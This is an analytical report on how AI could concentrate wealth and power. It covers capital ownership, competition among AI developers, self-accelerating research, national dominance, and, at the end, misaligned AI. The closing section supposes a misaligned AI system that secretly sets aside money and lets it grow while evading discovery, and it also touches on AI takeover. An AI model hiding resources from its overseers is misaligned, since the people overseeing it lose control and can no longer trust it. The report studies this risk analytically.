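If ownership stays the same, each percentage point added to the capital share raises the top 1%'s share of total income by 0.35 points, because they get 45% of capital income but only 10% of wages. If their share of capital income also grows to 60%, they end up with 45% of total income. If it shrinks to 30% as the capital share rises, their share of total income doesn't change. If everyone owned the same amount of capital, the rise in the capital share would reduce the top 1%'s share of total income from 6.4% to 3.7%, because their high salaries would make up a smaller part of the total.

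### Who owns capital now

The assumed 45% is realistic for the United States. The top 1% hold 32.5% of household wealth and about 51% of stocks and mutual funds, and AI should raise company profits more than income from most other assets. The comparison is approximate because the wealthiest 1% and the 1% with the highest incomes are not exactly the same people.

Trammell and Patel report that the wealthiest 1% of households held 54% of publicly traded shares in 2023, the next 9% held 39%, the next 40% held 6% and the bottom half held 1%. About 42% of Americans owned no stock in 2022. Liverance (2026), in *$1 Million in Stocks Puts You Ahead of 4 in 5 American*, puts the top tenth's share somewhat lower than Trammell and Patel's 93%, at 88% of household stocks held outside retirement accounts.

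Retirement accounts are spread far more widely than stocks and mutual funds as a whole. The top 0.1% hold only 1.2% of the money in defined-contribution pensions, whose value depends on how the investments perform, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Defined Contribution Pension Entitlements Held by the Top 0.1%* (2026). The same households own roughly a quarter of all stocks and mutual funds, an estimate that combines two other Federal Reserve series for the third quarter of 2025. *Corporate Equities And Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Top 0.1%* (2026) puts their holdings at $13.3 trillion, and *Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Top 1%* (2026) puts those of the whole top 1% at $28.3 trillion, which is about half of the total.

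Economists often summarise such distributions with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put the American Gini at 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for public stock. If wages shrank to nothing and everybody held the same mix of assets, the income Gini would rise to that of wealth, about 0.75. It would rise further if most of the income came from stocks. They write that the highest income Gini ever recorded for a country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

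### Saving and returns

A fortune's annual growth rate is its rate of return times the fraction of that return its owner reinvests. Suppose two families both earn 5% a year on their capital. One reinvests four-fifths of its return, so its wealth grows by 4% a year, while the other reinvests one-fifth and its wealth grows by 1%. After 30 years, the ratio of the first family's wealth to the second's is 2.4 times what it was. If AI raised the return to 20%, the same saving habits would produce growth of 16% and 4%, and the ratio would be about 26 times what it was. So the same difference in saving habits could widen wealth gaps far more in an economy with very high returns.

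The rich save more, according to studies that Trammell and Patel cite. Piketty attributes this to poorer people needing a larger part of their income for necessities. Trammell and Patel doubt that this is the main reason, since saving rises with income even among people who could buy necessities many times over. Heavy saving currently drives down the return on capital, which partly offsets the savers' gains, but under full automation it would no longer do so.

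Large fortunes can also earn higher returns than small ones. Wealth that earns 7% a year multiplies by 7.6 in 30 years, while wealth that earns 4% multiplies by 3.2. Suppose the top 1% started with 45% of all capital and earned 7%, everyone else earned 4%, and everyone reinvested everything. The top 1% would then hold 60% of capital, the figure in the third row of the table, after about 21 years, and 66% after 30.

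One reason for the difference is that some costs of investing are fixed. Spending $50,000 to investigate a company uses up 5% of a $1 million investment but only 0.005% of a $1 billion one. Piketty's evidence comes from American university endowments, where those that started larger earned higher returns between 1980 and 2010. He thinks the larger ones could hire better managers and invest in a wider range of assets. But endowments are a special group, so we can't use his figures to estimate how much higher a billionaire's returns are than those of a schoolteacher with an index fund.

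The wealth record suggests that three points is too large a gap to assume for the long run. The top 1%'s share rose from 22.5% in 1990 to 32.5% in 2026, which means their wealth grew about 1.4 percentage points a year faster than everyone else's. That figure already includes differences in saving and returns, and the effect of newcomers replacing families that dropped out of the group. At this pace, a share would take about 43 years to rise from 45% to 60%. The gap has been much wider recently. The Straits Times reports that the wealth of the top 0.1% grew by 40% in three years and that of the bottom 90% by 20%, a difference of more than five points a year. But the stock market made large gains in those years.

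Ownership can also spread out again. Piketty estimates, using different methods from the Fed's, that the top 1% held nearly half of American wealth in 1928 and 1929, and that their share then fell until the 1970s, when it began to rise again. He attributes such changes entirely to policy in an email quoted in The Spokesman-Review's *Surging stock market, Trump policies boost wealth for top 1%*.

Over very long periods, attitudes to risk also affect who owns capital. For example, an investor might be able to bet repeatedly on an investment that is equally likely to double or halve the money she puts in. If she risks a tenth of her wealth each time, her wealth will typically grow by 2% a round. If she risks half, it will typically grow by 6%. If she risks everything, she will typically gain nothing, since one doubling and one halving cancel out. The Kelly rule is to risk the fraction that gives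 the fastest typical growth, which here is one half. Trammell and Patel point out that if everyone saves at the same rate and has the same opportunities, people who invest in roughly this way will almost certainly own nearly everything in the end. This result holds as time goes to infinity, so we can infer little from it about the next 30 years.

### AI firms that stay private

Some investments are closed to ordinary savers. New companies often grow fastest while they are private, when only founders, early employees and large investors can own them. In the United States, private firms' share of corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19% today, according to Trammell and Patel. The usual explanation is that more of a company's value now consists of ideas and software. Outsiders find these hard to value, and a firm that published the details would help its competitors. A large investor can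 pay experts to examine the company, so it will offer a higher price than a cautious public would.

Trammell and Patel gave the example of an American who couldn't get direct exposure to xAI through a retirement account, while the sultan of Oman could. That example became outdated six months later, when SpaceX listed its shares. The Spokesman-Review reports that the listing also made Musk the world's first trillionaire.

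That case shows why a listing helps less than one might hope. Suppose a company is worth $10 billion when its early backers invest, $400 billion when it lists, and $800 billion later. If the public buys a tenth of it at the listing for $40 billion, it doubles its money, but its $40 billion gain is only about 5% of the total gain of $790 billion. To get much more, the public would have to buy earlier or buy a far larger share.

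Small investors have some indirect ways to invest in private companies. Listed companies can own stakes in private ones, as Microsoft does in OpenAI, and banks lend small depositors' money to private firms, though the depositors earn low returns. Others may also profit more from a new technology than its developers do. Trammell and Patel note that most of the growth the railways made possible went to people who bought and sold goods that were now cheaper to transport, rather than to railway owners. If AI follows that pattern, shareholders of ordinary listed companies could do well even if every AI developer stayed private. However, the firms best placed to use AI may also be new and private.

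Young companies also bring new people into the ranks of the richest. When a founder who started with little becomes a billionaire, some heir falls in the rankings, so concentrated ownership of start-ups widens wealth gaps within one generation but limits how long old fortunes stay at the top. Trammell and Patel expect this turnover to end if AI systems take over the work of entrepreneurs, because the people who already have capital would then own those systems too.

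### Houses and inheritances

The poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in homes, so they gain little when share prices rise. Suppose one household has $100,000 in a home and $20,000 in stocks, and another has $2 million in a home and $18 million in stocks. If stock prices double and house prices rise by a fifth, the first household's wealth grows by 33% and the second's by 92%, even though both own the same kinds of asset and neither invested more skillfully.

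Trammell and Patel think AI will do little for the value of an ordinary house, because a house plays no part in making computers, robots or energy. They don't think the land under it will make up for this. The median American house costs about $411,000, which would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana, so most of its value must come from the building or from being near other people. Their argument is weaker for cities where highly paid AI workers compete for a fixed number of homes, at least while AI companies still need those workers. To benefit from a rise in prices, homeowners would also have to keep their houses through any job losses, when some might be forced to sell.

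Inheritance becomes more important as wages shrink as a share of income. At present, each generation builds much of its wealth by saving from its pay, so a child of poor parents can catch up to some extent. If nearly all income came from capital, a person's wealth would depend mainly on how much their parents had per child and what fraction of it they passed on. Education and inherited talent would lose their economic importance. Anyone who spent the family's capital would have no salary to rebuild it from.

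Large families break up fortunes, but high returns can make up for this. When three children divide $900 million equally, each gets $300 million. If each inheritance grows by 4% a year after spending and taxes, it will reach $900 million in 28 years, or about a generation. At 1% growth this would take 110 years, and the family would have divided its money several more times by then.

Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that around half of what people leave to their heirs is money they had expected to live long enough to spend. Wealthy families can also set up trusts that stop descendants from spending the capital quickly. Zvi objects that talk of heirs is out of place in a world with such advanced technology, since he expects that technology to cure ageing. In that case there would be few inheritances, but the original owners would keep and reinvest their fortunes.

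### An IMF model of wages and wealth

AI could make pay more equal but wealth less equal. This is the central finding of *AI Adoption and Inequality* (Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli, 2025), an International Monetary Fund working paper. It uses a British survey of household finances from April 2016 to March 2020, with a sample of 28,588 employees that excludes the self-employed. About 60% of workers at the 90th percentile of income are in occupations where AI could do a large share of the tasks, compared with 15% at the 10th percentile. Earlier automation, by contrast, mostly affected routine work and hit low earners hardest. High earners also own the most wealth and hold a larger share of it in stocks, corporate bonds and pensions that rise with the market.

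In the model, people and machines divide up the tasks in each occupation. The wage is

wage = (fraction of tasks left to people) × (occupation's weight in the economy) × (total output) / (number of workers in the occupation).

AI therefore pushes wages down in exposed occupations by taking over tasks, and pushes wages up everywhere by increasing total output. Low earners lose few tasks and benefit from the extra output. High earners lose more tasks, but those who own capital also earn a higher return on it, because the supply of capital does not grow enough to meet the new demand.

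Rockall and colleagues compare the economy before and after each technology spreads, from 1980 to 2014 for automation and from 2014 to 2048 for AI. Changes in Gini coefficients below are in points on a 0-to-100 scale.

| Scenario | Capital share | Wage Gini | Wealth Gini | Output | Average wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier automation | +5.5 points | +2.05 | +6.89 | +9.6% | +0.2% |
| AI that only replaces work | +5.5 points | −1.73 | +7.18 | +10.6% | +0.2% |
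| AI that also makes some occupations more valuable | +5.5 points | −0.22 | +7.16 | +10.6% | +0.2% |
| AI that firms adopt only where it saves money | +10.2 points | −3.91 | +13.67 | +20.7% | −0.5% |

The narrowing of pay is the less robust of the two results. It nearly disappears when AI makes some occupations more valuable, because most of those are well paid. It becomes larger when firms choose how much AI to adopt, since replacing a highly paid worker saves more than replacing a low-paid one. In that version, Rockall and colleagues assume that the cost of adopting AI falls by 80%, as the price of industrial robots did between 1980 and 2014.

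The wealth result hardly depends on which workers AI replaces. In all four rows, the wealth Gini rises by about 1.3 points for every point that the capital share rises. But the 5.5-point rise in the capital share was observed only for earlier automation, and Rockall and colleagues assumed that AI would have the same effect in the two AI scenarios that use this figure.

The model also allows only 10% of households to invest in productive capital, a value chosen to match statistics for 2014. This limit probably exaggerates the widening, because many other households have pensions invested in shares and would get part of the higher return. On the other hand, the model has no start-ups that only the rich can buy. It also assumes that nobody changes occupation or becomes unemployed, and that AI creates no new kinds of job. The paper is therefore good evidence that wages and wealth can move in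 opposite directions, but much weaker evidence about how far either will move.

Under the identity at the start of this section, a 5.5-point rise in the capital share would increase the top 1%'s share of income by roughly 1.9 points, and a 10.2-point rise would increase it by roughly 3.6. Both increases are modest compared with the 10.5 points in the table there, which assumed a capital share of 70%.

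### How ownership could widen

If capital's share of income rises to 70%, the top 1%'s share of capital income must fall from 45% to 30% to keep their share of total income at 24% (first table, fourth row).

Pension funds are the most established way for people without fortunes to own companies, and because the funds already hold shares, their members gain automatically when profits rise. But workers pay into pensions out of wages, so they provide less of the new capital as wages shrink as a share of national income. Suppose workers save 10% of their wages and owners save 30% of their capital income. If capital receives 40% of national income, workers' savings equal 6% of national income and owners' savings 12%, so workers provide a third of new capital. If capital receives 70%, the figures are 3% and 21%, and workers provide an eighth. Pensions would therefore spread ownership most effectively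 if workers bought shares early, before the wage share fell much. Public wealth funds, which hold assets on behalf of all citizens, would depend less on wages.

More public listings would help most with companies that are still small. Trammell and Patel suggest loosening the rules for listed firms, tightening them for private ones, or taxing the two at different rates. They also suggest letting banks invest savings deposits more freely, so that small savings could earn the same returns as large ones. This would expose depositors or the state's deposit insurance to larger losses. Growing inequality could itself discourage listings, because a company has less reason to bear the costs of going public if ordinary savers have little to invest.

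Cheaper advice could narrow the gap in returns. If AI cut a small saver's yearly costs from 1% of her savings to 0.1%, her return would rise from 4% to 4.9%. Over 30 years, a fortune earning 7% would then grow relative to her savings by a factor of 1.8 instead of 2.3. AI might also make private companies easier to value, which would weaken the main reason for keeping the public from investing in them. Trammell and Patel accept that this could outweigh the trend towards private ownership, though they think it unlikely that returns will ever become equal. Many savers can already buy index funds with very low fees, so they have little left to save on costs.

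Wider stock ownership also exposes more families to losses when prices fall. Stocks made up a record 33% of American household wealth at the end of 2025, up from roughly 27% at the peak of the internet boom in 2000, according to Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026). A family that moves its savings into AI companies just before a crash would end up with less than if it had kept the money in a savings account.

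### Whether ownership matters amid abundance

If AI can produce everything people want, it may not matter much who owns it. Ben Thompson makes this objection to Trammell and Patel in *AI and the Human Condition*, an essay in his technology newsletter, Stratechery. He argues that in a world without jobs for people, robots could do every job for everyone, so even people who own no robots would have food, clothing and any service they could imagine. He also finds it odd to expect AI that powerful to remain under human control and subject to the property law of 2025. Finally, he notes that the share of Americans working in agriculture fell from 81% in 1810 to 1% two centuries later, but people found new and better-paid work that nobody in 1810 could have imagined.

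The history of farming is reassuring only while there are jobs that people do better than machines, or that buyers want people to do. Even with abundance, robots that could feed everyone will not necessarily do so, and a person with no wage and no capital can't buy even very cheap food. Zvi makes this point against those who would leave everything to the market, and adds that a very small tax would keep everyone in comfort. Preventing poverty would therefore be easy, but it would still take a deliberate decision.

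Thompson's doubts about property are harder to answer. Trammell and Patel do assume that people will still own the capital. Zvi thinks that if AI systems could own property, they would earn the best returns and eventually hold almost all of it, so the distribution among humans would matter little. Governments might also rewrite the rules of ownership well before then. Today's ownership would still matter in either case, because people with large fortunes would be in a strong position to influence the new rules.

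Thompson thinks that if everyone did have enough, much of the remaining complaint would be envy. He says opponents who count jealousy as part of human nature must also count people's wish for things made by other people, which would keep human work valuable. Zvi, too, sees nothing wrong with some people owning galaxies if everyone else is safe and rich. He cites a *Nature* review of many studies, which found no general link between economic inequality and poor well-being or mental health.

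The better reason to care about ownership is power, as Zvi acknowledges. He quotes the start-up investor Paul Graham, who used to say that technology billionaires did not turn their money into political influence. Graham still thinks it is rare, but no longer claims that it doesn't happen. Cheaper goods would not stop billionaires from buying influence. If AI made food, clothing and medical care ten times cheaper, a person with $50,000 a year would live far better. But someone with $50 million a year could still offer a thousand times as much for a television station, which goes to the highest bidder.

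## Judging whether a leading firm or country keeps its advantage

If AI moves income from workers to owners, owners as a group gain whichever firm wins. That income goes to a few people only if one or two firms, or one country, stay ahead for many years. If rivals keep up, they undercut each other, and much of the gain goes to customers as lower prices.

### What protects a leader

An AI developer pays to train a model once and then pays for the computing power used for every answer. Suppose training costs $10 billion and serving a customer costs $100 a year. A firm with 100 million customers spends $200 per customer in the first year, while a rival with 20 million spends $600. If both charge $300, the larger firm makes $10 billion that year and the smaller one loses $6 billion.

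This advantage lasts only as long as the model does. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* reports that models less than six months old brought in over 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter. A firm in that position has to pay the fixed cost repeatedly, and each time a well-funded rival has a chance to train a better model.

A rival also needs chips and electricity, and Anthropic has booked a great deal of both in advance. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) puts its purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing capacity. That is about 11 times its run rate (recent sales extrapolated to a full year). New capacity is hard to build. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of at least 20 American data-centre projects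 that local opposition stopped in the first three months of 2026.

But scarcity may enrich the suppliers more than the leader. Anthropic has agreed to rent chips from SpaceXAI, a direct competitor, for about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). That is about $37 billion a year, or almost half of Anthropic's revenue run rate. Many such commitments must be paid even if sales stop growing, so they would be a burden in a slump.

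Customers may find it hard to leave once they have built their software around one firm's model. Those who used Claude a year earlier now spend about nine times as much on it, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). This suggests that they like the product, but not that they couldn't switch. Stores of data probably protect a leader less than many people assume. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that AI companies now compete mainly to build the best virtual environments where models learn by doing. They add that a little market power might even be good, since the industry is highly innovative despite having few firms.

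Finally, a leader could use its AI to develop the next model faster than its rivals can, which would widen its lead.

### How far behind the followers are

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model's trained parameters, so its developer can't charge much for access. In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of the research institute Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap was 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. OpenAI took over eight months to gain that much, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026, so the gap looks larger when measured in points than in months.

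Other measurements give lags of three to eight months. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) uses a different index and finds that the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, although the best closed model was by then well ahead of both. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* finds that open-weight models are about seven months behind at reasoning about photos of IKEA furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones, which developers can't prepare for, and concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also warns that some hosting companies run open-weight models badly, which would exaggerate the gap.

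A close follower limits what the leader can charge for any task that the follower's model can do. The investment research firm Morningstar, cited by TechCentral.ie, estimates that the price of processing a given amount of text at a given level of performance has fallen by 97% since the end of 2024, from $17 to 50 cents. But profits need not fall too. Developers' costs have also dropped, and many customers move to newer, more expensive models rather than pay less for last year's quality. Anthropic's computing costs fell from 201% of its revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55% a year later.

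### Smith and Furman on competition

The economist Jason Furman, who advised President Obama, considers the AI industry fiercely competitive. Marginal Revolution's *Jason Furman on AI contestability* (2026) quotes his argument that AI companies have had to pass the gains from innovation on to customers because customers can switch so easily. OpenAI's standard subscription has cost $20 a month for three years, while the product has improved greatly.

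The history of the industry supports him. In September 2023, Vipra and Korinek (2024) described a market in which OpenAI's GPT-4 had a large technological lead and most of the sales. By November 2024, they had to revise their paper because 16 laboratories had surpassed the original GPT-4. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence Markets* (2026) counts the developers whose models offer the best available combinations of quality and price. Their number rose from two to eight in three years, and a developer typically stays in this group for only a few months. The OECD is more worried about structural risks in other parts of the industry.

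The economics blogger Noah Smith used to think AI might become a low-margin business like airlines. In April 2026, he wrote in Noahpinion's *What if a few AI companies end up with all the money* that coding agents had changed the situation and that Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to dominate. He expects this to last mainly because some uses of AI are adversarial. If thieves attack a bank with the best model, the bank needs one at least as good to defend itself, and a four-month-old model may be nearly useless however cheap it is. Smith expects the same in share trading, lawsuits, fraud prevention and advertising. He acknowledges that rivals could still catch up if progress slows.

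Revenue figures give each of them some support.

| Quarter | OpenAI revenue | Anthropic revenue | Anthropic's part of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | about $3.4 billion | $1.4 billion | 29% |
| First quarter of 2026 | $5.7 billion | $4.8 billion | 46% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $6.7 billion | $11.5 billion | 63% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | $17 billion | 63% |

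The 2026 figures for OpenAI come from Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Is Public* (2026). The earliest OpenAI figure and Anthropic's figure for the first half of 2026 were calculated from growth rates in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) and from half-year totals. The comparison makes Anthropic's revenue look higher relative to OpenAI's because Anthropic records the full value of certain sales through cloud companies, while OpenAI records only its own share of some partner sales, as Financial Express' *Anthropic vs OpenAI* (2026) explains.

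OpenAI lost its lead within a year, as Furman would expect, but the money went to the other large firm rather than to many small rivals. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that the two firms' combined run rate rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026.

Market shares for the whole industry are hard to find, but TechCentral.ie gives some for Vercel, a platform that lets software developers switch between models. In August 2026, open-weight models processed more than half of the text on Vercel, up from 13% in April. Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending, so its models must have cost at least nearly twice as much as the others, on average, for the same amount of text. Furman's account fits routine work that many models can do, while Smith's fits work for which customers want the best model. Vercel may not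 be typical, though, because switching is unusually easy there.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has much profit to protect yet. *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, puts third-quarter operating losses at $10.9 billion for OpenAI and $567 million for Anthropic. Their owners' wealth depends on what investors expect the firms to earn later. If Anthropic kept its lead, very few people would control the company. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi interprets its stock-market filing to mean that a special share lets the founders largely run the company for as long as enough of them stay.

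Leads in technology have been much smaller than leads in revenue. Epoch's index puts Meta's Muse Spark only one point below OpenAI's GPT-5.4, although Smith wrote in the month of Muse Spark's release that Meta seemed unable to keep up. *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (Parekh, 2026) gives Anthropic and OpenAI equal model scores in late November.

### How a small lead could grow

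Suppose a leader's AI is twice as capable as its rival's and begins to speed up its own development, so that its capability doubles every two months. The rival's still doubles every four. After t months, the ratio between them is

2 × 2^(t/2) / 2^(t/4) = 2 × 2^(t/4).

If the leader starts at twice the rival's level and doubles six times in a year while the rival doubles three times, the ratio between them grows from 2 to 16 (128/8). But if the rival gains the same speed-up after four months, the ratio stops growing at 4.

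| When the rival gains the speed-up | Ratio after a year | Time the rival then needs to reach the leader's current level |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 2 | 2 months |
| After 4 months | 4 | 4 months |
| After 8 months | 8 | 6 months |
| Not within the year | 16 | 16 months |

The rival started one doubling, or four months, behind the leader. If it gains the speed-up four months after the leader does, it is still four months behind at the end of the year, but the leader's AI is now four times as capable as the rival's, up from twice. So if progress accelerates, the gap in capability will widen even while open-weight models stay four months behind.

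In this example, the size of the lead depends on how soon the rival gets the speed-up. If the leader sells its best coding agent, rivals can use it in their own research almost at once, so the leader gains a much larger lead by keeping the agent to itself for eight months. But a large lead in capability may not bring large profits. A company that sorts invoices would pay little extra for a model 16 times as capable, while a bank under cyberattack might pay a great deal more.

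### Whether AI speeds up its own development

Anthropic and OpenAI have published measurements of this effect, many of which Cunningham and colleagues collect. Anthropic's engineers added about eight times as many lines of code per day to its software in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, its Mythos Preview model did better than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the Claude models of 2025. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on AI rises from almost nothing in February to roughly $600 in late August.

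None of these figures measures how much faster AI itself is improving. Companies can spend more and write more code without making better models. Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude makes them about four times as productive, but people judge such gains poorly, and Cunningham and colleagues think the estimate is very likely too high. An influential 2025 study of programmers found that AI slowed them down. Anthropic also has an incentive to be optimistic. According to Zvi, in its filing the company makes AI that improves AI the core of its business plan and warns that it will lose to its rivals without such AI.

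Cunningham and colleagues work out how strong the effect would have to be for progress to keep accelerating without any additional researchers or chips. A better model makes research more productive. More research produces more efficient algorithms, which need less computing power for the same result, and these make the next model better still. Progress accelerates by itself if

(return to research) × (research gain per index point) × (index points per unit of efficiency) > 1.

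The return to research is about 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The last factor is about 6.5, so a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to Epoch's index. To keep the gains from shrinking, each extra point would have to make research at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, more productive. Anthropic's fourfold gain, even if real, built up over about 16 points, which is only 9% a point. At that rate, a one-point improvement leads to a further 0.56 points, then 0.32, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 points before the effect dies out.

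The conclusion is sensitive to uncertain numbers. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year. If research effort only tripled, the return to research would be 2.1 and the threshold would drop to about 7%, which Anthropic's 9% exceeds. But if Claude made researchers only twice as productive, the gain would be 4% a point, below even that lower threshold. METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), by two of the paper's co-authors, calls the calibration very loose and says a long and rapid acceleration can't be ruled out. The feedback also seems to be getting stronger.

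Several bottlenecks could weaken the advantage a leader gets from using AI to speed up AI research. Testing a new idea usually takes chips as well as researchers, and in 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power for experiments. AI may also help with only part of the work. If two steps in training each use half the computing power and AI cuts one step's use by 90%, total use falls by 45%. Even eliminating that step's use entirely would cut the total by only 50%. AI might also become very good at research problems whose answers are easy to check without becoming much more useful to paying customers.

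Even feedback that eventually dies out can help a leader. Better models bring in revenue, which buys more chips, which help to train better models. Cunningham and colleagues consider it obvious that this feedback loop already operates within AI firms. But it operates at the leader's rivals too, and it widens the lead only where the leader gains more from it than they do.

### Outgrowing the world

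A country or firm could in principle outweigh all others without taking anything from them, simply by growing faster for long enough. If its share of world output is s and it grows by 30% a year while everyone else grows by 3%, it passes half of world output after

ln((1 − s)/s) / ln(1.30/1.03) years.

| Growth of the leader, with 3% elsewhere | Starting from 1% of world output | Starting from 25% |
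|---|---|---|
| 5% | 239 years | 57 years |
| 10% | 70 years | 17 years |
| 30% | 20 years | 5 years |

Economists disagree widely about how much AI will add to growth. Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI growth* (2025) lists estimates from 0.15 to about 30 percentage points a year. A country that started with a quarter of world output and grew 0.15 points a year faster than the rest of the world would need over 700 years to reach half.

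A leading country could also pull further ahead if larger economies grew faster. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which its author calls speculative, argues that they would once robots can build more robots. Suppose two blocs start with outputs of 60 and 40, and each bloc's annual growth rate in per cent is always a tenth of its output, so they start out growing at 6% and 4% a year. The larger bloc produces 69% of the total after 10 years and 93% after 16. If both had grown exponentially at the same rate, its share would have stayed at 60%.

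Trade among other countries makes it harder for a single country to outgrow the rest of the world. If the United States produces 25% of world output and the other countries trade freely with one another, they form a bloc of 75% that would outgrow it. The United States would therefore have to pass half of world output before it could outgrow them. Forethought thinks this could happen, because Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the industrial revolution and a comparable gain would take the United States to about 70%. That parallel is loose, since a small share is much easier to multiply than a large one. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

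A country trying to extend its lead would also have to do without foreign suppliers or bargain hard with them, because no country can make advanced chips alone. Forethought suggests that a government might accept a temporary drop in output if it expected very fast growth afterwards, or might cut its trade links gradually.

Imitation is probably the biggest obstacle to keeping a lead. Japan and China grew quickly by adopting technology that others had invented, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek built its R1 model partly by copying American training techniques. American AI firms would also want to sell their services to foreign factories, which would then make many of the new machines. Suppose the leading country grew 30% a year, and the rest of the world copied its methods after three years and then grew at the same rate. If the leader started with 25% of world output, its share would stop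 rising at 40%. Its government could try to keep the technology from spreading, but it would have to stop its own companies from making very profitable sales.

A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of the essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that secrets would become much easier to keep once AI systems replaced human researchers, because few people would know them. This is plausible for the details of new algorithms, but less so for robots and other physical products, which foreign buyers can take apart.

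For a company, the physical limits are even tighter. Forethought imagines a firm with a monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion of machines and buildings, while the rest of the world has $400 trillion. If the firm's capital doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. But Forethought estimates that capital would double once a year just after machines can do all work. At that rate, the firm would need almost nine years to overtake the rest of the world, even if the rest of the world stood still, and no developer has kept a lead for nearly that long. Forethought considers faster doubling more plausible if AI first improves itself far beyond the level needed to do all work. The government would also have strong reasons to intervene, because so much industry could be turned to making weapons.

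A leader might make its advantage permanent by claiming resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth, so a country that captured much of the rest could have an economy far larger than any other. But Forethought is unsure whether a country with 60% of world output could take much more than 60% of these unclaimed resources.

### Poorer countries

The economic gap between rich and poor countries can widen greatly without any one country dominating the world. The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 2021 that AI could reverse the gains that poorer countries have made through trade. These countries mostly export goods that rely on cheap labour or natural resources, and AI could reduce the need for both, while its profits go mainly to firms in rich countries. Suppose a shirt costs $6 to sew in a rich country and $2 to sew and ship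 from a poor one. If a robot in the rich country can sew it for $1.50, the poor country loses the factory, along with the wages and skills that would have helped it build more advanced industries.

Small differences in growth rates can open large gaps over time. Income per person in Britain was about five times Mali's in 1800 and is about 25 times Mali's today, according to Coefficient Giving's *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth*. Britain's income per person grew only about 0.7 percentage points a year faster, on average, over that period. If AI raised the difference to three points, the gap would grow fivefold again in 54 years.

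Free open-weight models give poorer countries access to AI only a few months behind the best, but these countries still need electricity, chips and firms that can put it to use. American workers use AI more than workers elsewhere, and Conversable Economist's *AI and future growth* (2026) describes survey evidence that links this to better personnel management. The World Bank warns that developing economies could fall further behind if they adopt little AI, according to Digital Watch's *World Bank says AI may reshape global growth trajectory*. Wider adoption would make their firms more productive, but it would not restore the advantage of cheap labour if robots elsewhere had become cheaper than their workers.

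## Tracing the effects of misaligned AI systems

A firm or country can turn a lead in AI into wealth only if its systems do roughly what it intends. Misaligned systems could send the gains to people who never planned for them, or leave nobody able to decide where the gains go.

### Whether control by AI counts as concentration

If AI systems controlled most of the world's capital and no person could overrule them, billionaires might still own shares on paper but would have little power. Whether this counts as concentrated economic power depends on the definition, and the choice of definition can change whether misalignment is estimated to increase or reduce concentration.

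In an example with invented numbers, a few people end up controlling most wealth in 20 of 100 futures where AI does what its owners intend. In another 100 futures, where AI is seriously misaligned, a few people control most wealth in 16 and AI systems control it in 12. In 9 of those 12, a few people still hold legal title to that wealth.

| What counts as concentration | Intended AI | Misaligned AI | Strength of misalignment as a cause |
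|---|---|---|---|
| A few people control most wealth | 20 | 16 | −4 points |
| A few people hold legal title to most wealth | 20 | 25 | +5 points |
| A few people, or AI systems, control most wealth | 20 | 28 | +8 points |

80,000 Hours uses the definition in the first row and treats a takeover by AI as a separate problem, which it ranks higher. Official wealth statistics match the definition in the second row because they record who owns assets, whether or not the owners control them.

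Someone with no capital may not care whether a trillionaire or an AI system outbids her for land. But the rich also lose if AI systems take control, so their interests and the likely remedies differ between the two cases. It is therefore clearer to count only people, firms and countries as holders of concentrated power, and to estimate control by AI separately. The third row also raises a counting problem, because a million copies of one model could behave like one owner or like a million separate owners.

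### Systems that gather resources for themselves

Money and computing power are useful for almost any goal, so a misaligned AI system has a reason to acquire them. To affect the distribution of wealth, it would have to get hold of assets, keep them for years and make them grow faster than everyone else's.

Suppose a system secretly sets aside $1 million. If the money doubles every year, it reaches $1 trillion in 20 years, which is about half a percent of American household wealth today. If it grows by 20% a year, reaching $1 trillion takes 76 years. Suppose someone has a 20% chance each year of discovering the hoard and seizing it. The chance that it survives for 20 years is then 0.8^20, or about 1.2%. If a thousand systems tried this, about 12 would succeed if their outcomes were independent, but they would hardly be independent, because investigators would learn from the first discovery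 what to look for.

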